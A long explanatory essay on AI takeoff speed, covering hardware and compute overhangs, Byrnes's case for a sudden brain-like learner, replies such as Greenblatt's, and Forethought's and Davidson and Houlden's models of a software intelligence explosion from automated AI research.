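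Chess also shows that a new method may not suit old machines. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which relies on a neural network, needed about twice as much computing power as Stockfish to reach the same strength on a 1990s processor. Larger networks might not run on such a machine at all. If a future learning method needs large amounts of fast memory or some other feature that today's AI chips lack, developers will have to wait for new chips before using it widely.

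### Gaming chips and image recognition

AlexNet, the neural network that set a record at recognising objects in 2012, was trained on hardware designed for video games. Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, used two Nvidia graphics cards that together cost roughly $1,000. Nvidia had already sold similar cards in huge numbers. Researchers had been training networks of this kind to recognise images since the late 1980s. The newer ingredients were ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs dating from 2009, and software that ran the networks efficiently on graphics cards.

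Supercomputers had been about as fast as the two cards since around 2000. A commenter on Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) explains the delay with an argument from the roboticist Hans Moravec that nobody would let AI researchers use a supercomputer until AI had been shown to work, so the field had to wait until a student could buy enough computing power. If this is right, fast enough hardware existed for about a decade before AI researchers could use it, though a researcher with a supercomputer in 2000 would still have lacked the photographs.

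The release began with only a moderate jump. In the annual ImageNet contest, the best error rate fell from about 28% in 2010 to 26% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16% in 2012. At the earlier rate, a gain of that size would have taken about four years, so AlexNet put the field roughly three years ahead. Two earlier results are weak evidence of a trend, but AI Impacts also concludes that the jump amounted to less than ten years of progress at the earlier rate.

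AlexNet's success persuaded other researchers to put more hardware behind the same approach, but this scale-up took much longer. Jones wrote in 2020 that the compute used for the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months, or about 11-fold a year, mostly because developers were spending more. Later estimates of the growth rate, which cover longer periods, are lower. At either rate, the catch-up took years because developers usually had to show good results at one scale before anyone would pay for the next.

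### The money behind GPT-3

Jones thought a much faster catch-up was about to begin. OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3's significance, the model was over ten times larger than any earlier neural network and surprised most observers by continuing to improve with size. Jones put its cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending around $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. Any of them could therefore afford a model 100 times bigger, and Jones expected such projects within months.

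Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to that size. Jones admitted that he had underestimated how hard it would be to convince people with large budgets. OpenAI trained its next big model, GPT-4, mostly in 2022, using 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, according to Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). That increase took a little over two years, when it would have taken about three at the usual growth rate of 4-fold a year. Jones had also thought that existing budgets could support a 1,000-fold increase in the very near future. xAI's Grok 4 passed that mark in 2025, five years after GPT-3, which is almost exactly how long a 1,000-fold increase takes at 4-fold a year.

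Jones was right that much bigger models were affordable and would be much more capable. But the unused resource was mostly money. He calculated that the chips behind GPT-3 were worth about 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter, so several projects 100 times the size could have used up Nvidia's whole supply. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips was also harder than connecting hundreds. The supply of AI computing grew quickly after 2022, but manufacturers had to make the chips first.

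Disbelief caused part of the delay. Google researchers had invented the transformer, and one of Jones's commenters asked why the company hadn't already trained a model like GPT-3. Another replied that Google's main AI group preferred projects that would soon be useful in products, while its subsidiary DeepMind expected to build intelligence one component at a time, as neuroscientists worked out the parts of the brain. OpenAI had less money, and bet that simple methods would keep improving with scale. The commenter was judging these companies from outside, but the account fits what happened, since OpenAI's richest competitors took years to follow even after it published its results.

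A more efficient method could spread faster than GPT-3's recipe did. Google would have needed hundreds of thousands of chips and perhaps a billion dollars to follow Jones's suggestion. But if a new method beat today's best models with a hundredth of the compute, any large laboratory could test it on hardware it already had.

### Simple ideas that came late

Steven Byrnes expects a new kind of learner to replace language models suddenly, so he has to explain why nobody has found it yet. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he concedes that people rarely overlook a very profitable breakthrough for years, but he gives four examples that he thinks they overlooked: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, nuclear chain reactions, and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where the batter usually hits the ball.

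The wheeled suitcase is an example of an idea that people missed. Wheels and suitcases both existed long before an American luggage maker patented a way of combining them in 1972. Bitcoin, which appeared in 2009, also used techniques that cryptographers had known for years. So the fact that nobody has found an idea is weak evidence that it doesn't exist or must be complicated.

Failure to find a simple idea is stronger evidence that none exists when many capable people are looking. Few engineers were trying to improve suitcases in 1960, while companies now spend billions of dollars a year on AI research. Byrnes answers with the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous mathematical conjecture that remains unproved despite a $1 million prize. He argues that its proof might turn out to be short, since many proofs that look elegant afterwards took a great deal of work to find. That is possible, but we can't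 infer that a problem has a simple solution from the fact that it is unsolved. His better example is that researchers were confused for decades about how to reason from statistics to causes, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a fairly simple framework.

Finding an idea late doesn't mean its effects will be sudden. Wheeled suitcases took about two decades to become widely used, partly because the upright version with a long handle didn't appear until the late 1980s. Bitcoin was worth almost nothing for its first two years. The torpedo bat spread through professional baseball within weeks of attracting attention, since manufacturers could make it with their existing wood and machines, but its effect on hitting was so small that people still argue about whether it helps.

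Nuclear chain reactions had by far the largest effects of the four, though Byrnes calls them only arguably an example, because physicists first had to understand the nucleus. After chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, physicists in several countries quickly saw that a bomb might be possible and discussed the underlying physics in public. Building one still took the United States until 1945 and required an enormous industrial programme. The energy in uranium was always there, but the factories to extract it had not been built. AI developers already have data centres, so a new learning method would need far less construction before anyone could use it.

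## Could a new kind of learner appear suddenly and need little compute?

If *Foom & Doom 1* is right, a new learning method would hardly need the data centres at all. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain to prepare for AI that works on similar principles, published the essay in June 2025 and amended it in July 2026. He predicts that a small group will develop a new kind of learner on a few ordinary chips, in a world not very different from today's. His argument is the strongest current case for a sudden jump, and it has five steps:

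1. The human brain shows that a fairly simple and far more efficient way of learning exists.
2. Language models don't have it, because they get most of their ability by imitating people.
3. A machine that did have it could learn to human level on about one gaming chip.
4. Once the method does anything impressive, another 0 to 30 person-years of research will take it to superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in almost every field.
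5. The takeoff will therefore last between zero and two years, even if the AI does nothing to improve itself.

Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him and expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He thinks the new learner is probably 5 to 25 years away, though he says nobody knows.

### The cortex as an example

Byrnes's main evidence for the first step is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons, and Byrnes believes nearly all of it runs the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about how this algorithm works. Existing simulations have no practical use, but a correct and complete theory would let programmers build one that could talk, control a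 body and do science.

Readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform can apply the argument to the whole brain, because its design has to fit in the genome. People invented farming, computers and rockets using the same brain design that evolved on the savannah. A person can also learn to steer an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone collecting training data first. Byrnes expects the new learner to pick up jobs the same way, without developers having to prepare it for each one.

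One commenter on the essay doubts that the cortex holds any important secret. Brains can't adjust their connections in quite the same way as artificial networks, so neuroscientists might fail to recognise a familiar algorithm in the brain. The commenter also points to several recent designs that work differently from the transformer but perform only about as well. This could mean that most of the remaining gains will come from scale. But all these designs learn to predict text, so they may share a weakness that a different kind of learner would avoid.

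Brains may also learn quickly because evolution prepared them for particular subjects. In an interview for *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, the former DeepMind researcher Adam Marblestone suggests that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, such as recognising faces. Those built-in preferences wouldn't help an AI predict how a protein folds. If Marblestone is right, an AI that copied the brain's method would be impressive in fewer fields than Byrnes expects. However, people have also become good at mathematics and physics, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them.

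### Learning without imitation

A language model that often sees certain words in a context starts to produce them in that context. People don't learn this way. Someone who hears a phrase they don't understand asks what it means instead of starting to repeat it. Byrnes also points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children did in Nicaragua. He expects that a language model trained without any grammatical text would never produce grammar.

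Imitation gives a model a lot of ability early on, but Byrnes thinks it becomes much less useful once the model has absorbed what people already know. A learner that doesn't imitate has to work out almost everything before it can hold a conversation, so it looks useless for most of its development. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any person then takes little more work.

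Byrnes believes that language models will never reach superintelligence, but he doesn't argue for this and says only that events will soon test it. His test of general intelligence is whether an AI could found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and Transformer credits this with much of the recent progress in reasoning and coding. A model trained this way can find solutions that no person has written down. Imitation therefore doesn't set a firm limit in fields where a computer can check the answer, though running a company offers far fewer such checks.

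A jump would require a new method that is much better than language models when it arrives. That could happen even if language models don't fail, but it becomes harder as they improve.

### Ten chips instead of a data centre

Byrnes guesses that the new learner could reach human level with a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a human lifetime but within his range.

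Training on a single gaming chip might take many months, so Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s instead and finish in a couple of weeks. At 35% of their maximum speed, ten H100s would take 66 days to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Finishing in two weeks would take nearly 50 chips, or a more efficient learner. A run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would cost about $50,000 at $3 an hour for each chip, roughly the rate behind Karpathy's $73 figure for nanochat.

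If Carlsmith's central estimate is right instead, ten chips would need nine years, and the cost would rise to about $2.4 million.

These figures assume that a brain-like learner would run well on AI chips. Another commenter on the essay thinks it wouldn't, for a reason similar to Cannell's worry about memory. A brain has an enormous number of connections, many of them long, and chips are much slower at passing signals along such connections than at multiplying. The commenter's figure of 5,000 modern chips to match one brain came from a chatbot, and the commenter hadn't checked it.

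Even if the figure is right, the largest laboratories would have enough compute. OpenAI probably had 870,000 H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, which could run 174 such brains at human speed. If the work divided well, the same chips could instead run one brain 174 times as fast and give it 30 years of experience in about two months. So unsuitable chips would make a breakthrough by a small group unlikely, but they wouldn't prevent a jump at a large company.

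The same commenter makes another argument, which applies to large companies too. In image recognition, transformers beat older networks only on tasks that are hard enough. If a brain-like network also has to be very large before it shows any advantage, researchers with ten chips would see nothing worth pursuing. Larger laboratories would have to pay for expensive experiments even though cheap ones had shown no promise.

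### The missing bottleneck

Byrnes's estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of research is the boldest part of his scenario. In *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future by a group of forecasters, the same gain in capability takes millions of person-years. Byrnes's figure is so much lower partly because he starts counting when the new method can already do intellectual work that language models can't, which leaves out the years of unimpressive research that may come first.

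Byrnes thinks the rest would be quick because there are many easy ways to improve on a human brain. Developers could make an artificial brain bigger or faster, run many copies that share what they learn, or make it more interested in ideas than in gossip. One reply, based on Christiano's argument for gradual progress, is that developers could use the same improvements earlier to make up for a mediocre algorithm. The first human-level AI would then already be big, fast and widely copied, and those easy gains would no longer be available.

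Byrnes answers with what he calls the rate-limiter argument. If adding copies is easy, developers will do it at once, and a shortage of copies won't be what holds the AI back. The same goes for speed and size. But it can't go for everything, because then nothing would hold the AI back and it would already be superintelligent. A smooth takeoff needs a bottleneck with three properties:

- The AI can do impressive things in spite of it.
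- The AI can't become superintelligent until researchers remove it.
- Researchers can't remove it even with hundreds of person-years of work.

Language models have had bottlenecks like this, because each generation has needed more chips and better data. Byrnes argues in his July 2026 addition that a brain-like learner would need little of either. Thousands of small technical problems could also be a bottleneck, but that would contradict his first step, that the method is fairly simple. If researchers get stuck on details, he expects them to find the answers in a "neuroscience overhang" of 100,000 papers about how the brain works. Nobody yet knows which details matter, but he thinks that would become clear once somebody understood the general principle.

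The argument has a sound structure, because anyone who expects a smooth takeoff after a paradigm change should be able to say what would slow it down. But that Byrnes can't think of a bottleneck is only weak evidence that there won't be one, since nobody has built the technology. Before 1986, for example, nobody could have predicted that the best superconductors would be brittle and therefore hard to use.

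### Greenblatt's reply

In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says he thinks the first version of the new method would be very inefficient. It might need 1,000 times the computation a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts, though it would be better than them at some tasks. Using Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computation, that is 10^27 FLOP, twice the compute of Grok 4's training run.

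A system like this would have all three properties. It could do impressive things on a huge cluster, but a small group couldn't build it, and researchers would need time to make it 1,000 times more efficient. If efficiency improved 3-fold to 6-fold a year, as it may have for language models, a 1,000-fold improvement would take four to six years. Greenblatt expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

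He adds that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but researchers needed many years to get from the basic idea to today's systems.

Greenblatt also looks at how much compute it takes to get from a skilled human level to a clearly superhuman one. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best Go player to somewhat above the best in 25 hours. From results like this, he estimates that going from two standard deviations above the median player to 7.5 above it takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. He expects slower gains from AI systems that match top experts, about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, the same climb of 5.5 standard deviations would take

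10^(5.5 ÷ 1.2) ≈ 38,000

times as much compute. Whether this would slow a takeoff depends on how many chips the method needs when it first reaches the skilled human level. The table assumes that every training run takes the same time and that the method works equally well on more chips.

| Extra compute needed | Chips needed at the end, starting from 10 | Chips needed at the end, starting from 200,000 |
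|---|---|---|
| 30-fold | 300 | 6 million |
| 300-fold | 3,000 | 60 million |
| 38,000-fold | 380,000 | 7.6 billion |

If the method starts on ten chips, existing data centres could supply the whole increase, even in the slowest case. If it starts on 200,000 chips, the increase would take between a third of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 and several hundred times that number, so developers would have to wait for new chips or better algorithms. Byrnes and Greenblatt therefore disagree mostly about how efficient the method will be when people first notice it.

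Byrnes expects a new kind of learner to use little compute at first, for two reasons. Researchers would rather spend a few months speeding up an algorithm than wait a year for each experiment, so he thinks they would make most of the easy efficiency gains early. And a method that can only do what language models already do will struggle to attract money, so its inventors would have few chips.

Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results earlier by combining an unfinished version of the new method with language models, or by also training it on large amounts of human work. Byrnes replies that imitation would interfere with learning, just as Alice would learn less if she had a reflex to repeat whatever Bob said. Greenblatt's position seems stronger, because developers need to find only one combination that works. DeepMind's original AlphaGo, for example, first learned from human games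 and then improved by playing against itself. Greenblatt guesses that it also passed through the range of human skill more slowly than AlphaGo Zero did.

### If the method needs twenty ideas

Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* asks why so little work should remain after the first impressive result. The commenter supposes that the brain's method depends on 20 separate innovations. Evolution generally keeps only changes that are useful by themselves, so a brain with half of the innovations must have worked too. AI researchers who had found half of them might have a system that was very expensive, or only as capable as an unskilled worker, and finding the other half could take years.

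Someone replying to the comment points out that engineers don't have to follow evolution's order. People developed the steam engine through many cruder machines that all worked, but someone who copies a modern engine one part at a time may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place. Much of what evolution did between rats and humans may also be irrelevant to a computer. For example, a larger brain needed more blood vessels, but a programmer can enlarge a model by changing one number and renting more chips.

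Byrnes accepts that there will be unfinished versions, but says they won't be impressive until almost everything is in place. This partly protects his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years from counterexamples, since any early result can count as unimpressive. It also makes the estimate a poor guide to how long the whole project would take.

The prediction of a takeoff within two years doesn't depend much on exactly how much work the last stage requires. Suppose Byrnes's estimate is 100 times too low and the last stage takes 3,000 person-years. If the first impressive result persuaded 3,000 researchers to switch to the new method, they could finish in about a year, provided they could all work at the same time. But if the work required a sequence of 20 discoveries, each depending on the one before, it would take longer however many people joined.

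Byrnes thinks takeoff could be this fast without any self-improvement because he expects Bostrom's "recalcitrance" to be low once the right method exists. Others who expect a fast takeoff usually assume that progress gets harder and that AI systems supply enough extra research to overcome this. Byrnes thinks AI research by the new system would shorten the last part of an already short takeoff. In his fastest case, a single training run reaches both the first impressive result and superintelligence within a week. He thinks a cautious developer with a big lead could slow this down by months at most.

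### Two views of algorithmic progress

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes traces the disagreement to an older debate between two schools of thought. As he describes them, the first holds that researchers working on a machine-learning task quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The second holds that every method leaves many possible improvements, which take thousands of person-years to find and eventually make the method many times more efficient.

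Byrnes loosely associates the first school with Christiano, the best-known defender of a gradual takeoff. The connection makes sense as long as the method stays the same. If researchers quickly find the improvements a method allows, no large reserve of easy ones is left to cause a sudden jump.

The first school's belief makes sudden progress unlikely for language models, but the school makes an exception for new paradigms, where the same belief makes a sharp jump likely. Suppose the first version of a new learner needs 10,000 times as much compute as the best possible version. Researchers would need more than eight years to close that gap if the second school is right and efficiency improves 3-fold a year, but they might close it in one year if the first school is right.

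Byrnes belongs to the first school. His audit of language models gives it some support, because he found surprisingly small gains from new learning algorithms after the transformer, but he doesn't consider this strong evidence. He also mentions image recognition, which he hasn't checked. Image recognition and chess both seem to support the second school, because efficiency gains in both fields built up over many years.

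Byrnes gives two reasons why a brain-like learner would improve faster than language models have. It wouldn't depend on developers collecting better data, and its training runs would be cheap enough for researchers to test many ideas quickly. The second reason is doubtful, because thousands of researchers could afford to experiment with networks like AlexNet, and efficiency gains still took years. But most of these researchers were trying to recognise images more accurately rather than cut training costs, so the gains may have been easier to find than the delay suggests.

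### The search for learners that need less experience

When Byrnes published his essay, he could reasonably assume that alternatives to language models would stay poorly funded and obscure. Since then, investors have put large sums into some of them. Transformer reports on several companies whose founders doubt that scaling up language models is enough.

| Company | Founder or head | Approach | Recent funding |
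|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models, which predict how actions change the world | over $1 billion |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver | Learning by trial and error, without human data | over $1 billion |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li | World models | $1 billion |
| Odyssey | Oliver Cameron | World models | $310 million |
| Unreasonable Labs | Yuan Cao | Language models combined with explicit reasoning about concepts | $13.5 million |

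Driving shows the inefficiency these researchers hope to reduce. The journalist who wrote the article needed 50 hours of supervised driving to qualify for a Florida licence. Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, the real miles took 6.7 million hours, more than 130,000 times as long as the journalist's practice. But a 16-year-old has already spent over 90,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move, and if those count, the ratio falls to about 70. Many of Waymo's miles also came after its cars could already drive. So even for one skill, the size of the human advantage depends heavily on what counts as training.

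LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, wants a system that predicts the important features of a scene and ignores the exact pixels. V-JEPA 2, a model that Meta built on this principle, let a robot move objects it hadn't seen before. LeCun wants to combine such a model with a second system that acts and learns from the results. The second system could use the model to predict what an action would do before trying it, so it could learn from fewer mistakes in the real world.

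Silver's plan is the closest to Byrnes's scenario. He led the work on AlphaZero at DeepMind and now hopes to reach superintelligence without imitating human data. But AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, far more than any person could. That was practical because a computer can play Go quickly and always determine the winner. A learner that needed millions of attempts at running a hospital could get them only in an excellent simulation.

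So far, the alternatives seem to need a lot of resources. Cameron told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly as advanced as language models were at the time of GPT-2. Improving them will take far more data, and some startups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. Cao's company had an early success when its system proposed a layered material like a butterfly's wing, but the journalist and an editor got a similar-looking design from an ordinary language model.

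The money makes Greenblatt's version more plausible. At $3 an hour for each H100, a billion dollars would pay for about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, almost as much as Grok 4's training run. Silver or LeCun could therefore test an inefficient early version at a scale that Byrnes's small group couldn't afford. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever likewise thinks the field has returned to an age of research, this time with big computers, after what he calls an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025.

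The heads of the largest laboratories also take the possibility seriously. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI as betting that researchers will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. Even at the scale of 2023, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was worth only about two and a half years of growth in effective compute, so Altman's bet is much more modest than Byrnes's.

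### Continuing where language models stop

Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, addresses people who think that AGI must be far away because it needs a new paradigm. Alexander estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form,

chance of waiting more than t years = T ÷ (T + t)

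The transformer was nine years old in 2026. With T = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years for an equally important advance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, so there is a 25% chance that it comes sooner. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance that it comes within about five years. The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as important as the transformer, and more than 48 years for one as important as deep learning. These estimates reflect how little we know about when advances will come, and the formula can't be used to predict whether the next one would be enough for AGI.

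In the discussion below *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt gives a lower figure, about a 20% chance of AGI within a decade even if progress in language models stalls. He bases this on the falling price of compute. He estimates that a training run with the computation of a human lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030, which will let many more people experiment at that scale.

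Alexander agrees with the overhang argument about hardware. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and he thinks developers spent most of that time scaling up. They wouldn't have to scale up again for a new method, because any leading laboratory could quickly give it enough compute to train a model the size of a human brain.

But he doesn't expect a jump. As long as language models keep improving with scale, laboratories have little reason to risk money on anything else. If the improvement stops, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing ideas, and then progress from the same point at the same rate. He thinks new paradigms have mostly let scaling continue after an older method stopped benefiting from it.

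This fits a successor that is only slightly better than language models when laboratories adopt it. It fits less well if they wait a long time, because researchers elsewhere could keep improving the successor on small computers while the laboratories bought more chips. The laboratories' reluctance to switch early could therefore help cause the jump that Alexander doesn't expect.

### Language models as the inventors

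Language models might become superintelligent before any other method is ready. A new learner could still be a great improvement, but very capable AI would already exist when it arrived, so a small group would be much less likely to overtake everyone else. Byrnes's scenario would then be wrong even if he is right about the brain.

Even if language models fall short, they might still be good enough to discover their successor. Marblestone told Transformer that a scaled-up model might find a way for AI to keep learning after training, because it would be a capable researcher. He doesn't expect this soon, since he thinks it will be hard for models to get outside the paradigm that produced them. Others in the industry are betting on automated AI researchers within a year or two.

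Byrnes expects language models to help with the discovery the way search engines and programming tools do. He adds that it wouldn't matter much to him if they made it alone, because the world would still face the same dangerous learner. But a discovery made by language models alone would affect how suddenly that learner improved. A laboratory whose AI systems could make such a discovery could also set thousands of copies to work on the remaining problems the same day. If the last stage really took 3,000 person-years, the laboratory would no longer have to persuade 3,000 people to change fields.

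## Could AI systems doing the research release the overhang?

If AI systems could do everything that human AI researchers do, a laboratory could put hundreds of thousands of them to work on better algorithms, use those algorithms to run more and smarter AI researchers on the same chips, and repeat the process. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, examines whether this loop would keep speeding up without new hardware, which would be a software intelligence explosion. The explosion wouldn't depend on inventing a new kind of learner or crossing any other threshold, because ordinary improvements would speed up the research that produces them.

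### More researchers against harder problems

Forethought explains the loop with an imaginary laboratory. Its chips can at first run one artificial researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because ideas get harder to find faster than the laboratory gains researchers: the number of papers needed triples with each doubling of efficiency, while the number of researchers only doubles.

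If each doubling instead takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first doubling still takes two months, but the second takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. The times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings fits into eight months. The pace stays constant if each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as many papers as the last, speeds up if it takes fewer, and slows down if it takes more.

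Researchers summarise this race in one number, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. If R is all the research done so far and A is efficiency, then in suitable units

A = R^r

To double A, the laboratory has to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

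2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is above 1, this factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. When r is below 1, progress slows down, which Forethought calls a fizzle. In the imaginary laboratory, r is 0.63 in the slow case and 1.7 in the fast case.

The table shows how long ten doublings would take, which is a gain of about a thousandfold, if the first one took three months.

| r | Second doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten (months) |
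|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 74 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| 1.2 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 19 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

With r at 1.2, the laboratory gets its thousandfold gain in 19 months instead of the 30 it would take at a constant pace. Progress accelerates, but nobody would see a leap in any single month, since even the tenth doubling takes about a month. But if r stayed at 1.2 forever, all further doublings would fit into the next eight and a half months. Something would have to stop the process before then, because no program can become infinitely efficient.

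Progress that fizzles out can also be fast for a while. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 but the first doubling of efficiency takes only a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in ten months.

### Estimating r

Nobody can measure r for artificial researchers that don't exist yet, but we can estimate it for human researchers, who have been improving software for decades. If the number of people in a field doubles and efficiency doubles 1.4 times over the same period, r is about 1.4. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition is also about 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (used for problems such as production planning), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing programs use data, and 3.5 for programs that check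 whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Forethought's best guess for AI is between about 1 and 4, or between about 0.5 and 2 if the hardware stays fixed.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from the image-recognition figure and adjust it step by step.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of training image-recognition programs | 1.4 |
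| Better training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training stage | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger computers to find new ideas on | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The step from 1.4 to 2.8 depends on what counts as a doubling. Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when it improves research as much as running twice as many copies would. They estimate that doubling training efficiency is worth about two such doublings, because developers can use it to train a cleverer model. A thousandfold improvement in software therefore requires only about a 32-fold improvement in training efficiency, which makes the gains in the earlier table less dramatic than they look. A 32-fold improvement is equivalent to about 1.5 years of growth in effective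 compute at the 10-fold a year that Davidson and Houlden use.

Davidson and Houlden take 1.2 as their median and allow for a range of 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings take less than eight months in the simple formula at the top of that range and about 4,500 years at the bottom. The median rests on several guesses, any of which could move it below 1. Without the adjustment for improvements after the main training stage, for example, the same calculation gives about 0.8. Their 60% probability that progress would accelerate, which is close to even odds, is a fair summary of this evidence.

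In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate r more simply, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about 3-fold a year, which gives an r of 1. If efficiency has instead been growing 10-fold a year, as Anson Ho guesses for all stages of training combined, r would be 2.1.

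In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that returns to research could keep growing like this, because good ideas become harder to find. He cites research on computer chips, where doubling the number of transistors takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But r can be above 1 even when ideas are getting much harder to find. An 18-fold increase is about four doublings of research effort, and transistor counts doubled roughly 20 times over the same four decades, so r for chips was about 5.

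Thorstad's better argument is that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear improvement in performance, as it has in chess. A thousandfold gain in efficiency might therefore make an artificial researcher only somewhat better at research. In moving from 1.4 to 2.8, Davidson and Houlden assume that efficiency gains improve research ability much more than this. They base this assumption partly on small machine-learning experiments and partly on studies of how productivity varies between people.

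### How much faster on the first day?

The three-month doubling in the table is roughly Davidson and Houlden's estimate of the recent pace of software progress, with human researchers in charge. Full automation would raise that pace even before the AI systems had built better versions of themselves. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much thinking, but they expect far less than 900 times as much progress.

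They have two reasons. Thinking is only one ingredient of research, and they assume that multiplying all of it by some factor speeds up progress by the square root of that factor. Researchers who work in parallel also duplicate each other's efforts, so extra copies help less than extra speed. On their median assumptions the gain is

30^(0.5 × 0.6) × 30^0.5 ≈ 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15

where the 2.8 comes from the extra copies and the 5.5 from the extra speed. Five AI researchers interviewed about the same scenario gave answers that imply a 10-fold speed-up of software progress, or 28-fold when they estimated each source of the gain separately. Davidson and Houlden settle on 8-fold, with a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will probably have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives.

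If every time in the earlier table is divided by eight, ten doublings take 2.4 months at an r of 1.2 and about nine months at 0.8. The distinction between an explosion and a fizzle gets most of the attention, but within this range the initial speed-up makes a bigger difference. Davidson and Houlden's full formula makes r matter even less in the early months. Because extra labour brings diminishing returns, they multiply the exponent by a factor p,

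2^(p × (1/r − 1))

and their median assumptions make p about 0.3. Doubling times then change more slowly in either direction. Starting eight times faster than today, ten doublings take 3.2 months when r is 1.2 and 4.8 months when it is 0.8.

Davidson and Houlden made their forecast by running many simulations, varying each uncertain quantity, including how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They measured the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace, with software and hardware together increasing effective compute about 10-fold a year.

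| Progress from software alone | Chance that it happens within a year | Chance that it happens within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

ChatGPT came three years after GPT-2. A similar advance in four months, starting from AI that already matches human researchers, would leave governments very little time to react, even if capability rose smoothly. Davidson and Houlden describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers.

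The simulations may start too abruptly. The first AI systems able to do all of AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. Forethought points out that 10 million such systems would do only as much as a few thousand people. Companies would also automate some tasks years before others. Once AI could do 95% of the work, human researchers could concentrate on the remaining 5%, giving it 20 times as much attention as before. Much of the 8-fold speed-up could therefore arrive before full automation. That fits Christiano's argument that a slightly worse system usually comes first. But Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual approach to full automation and reached the same broad conclusions, so a gradual start doesn't rule out a very fast year later.

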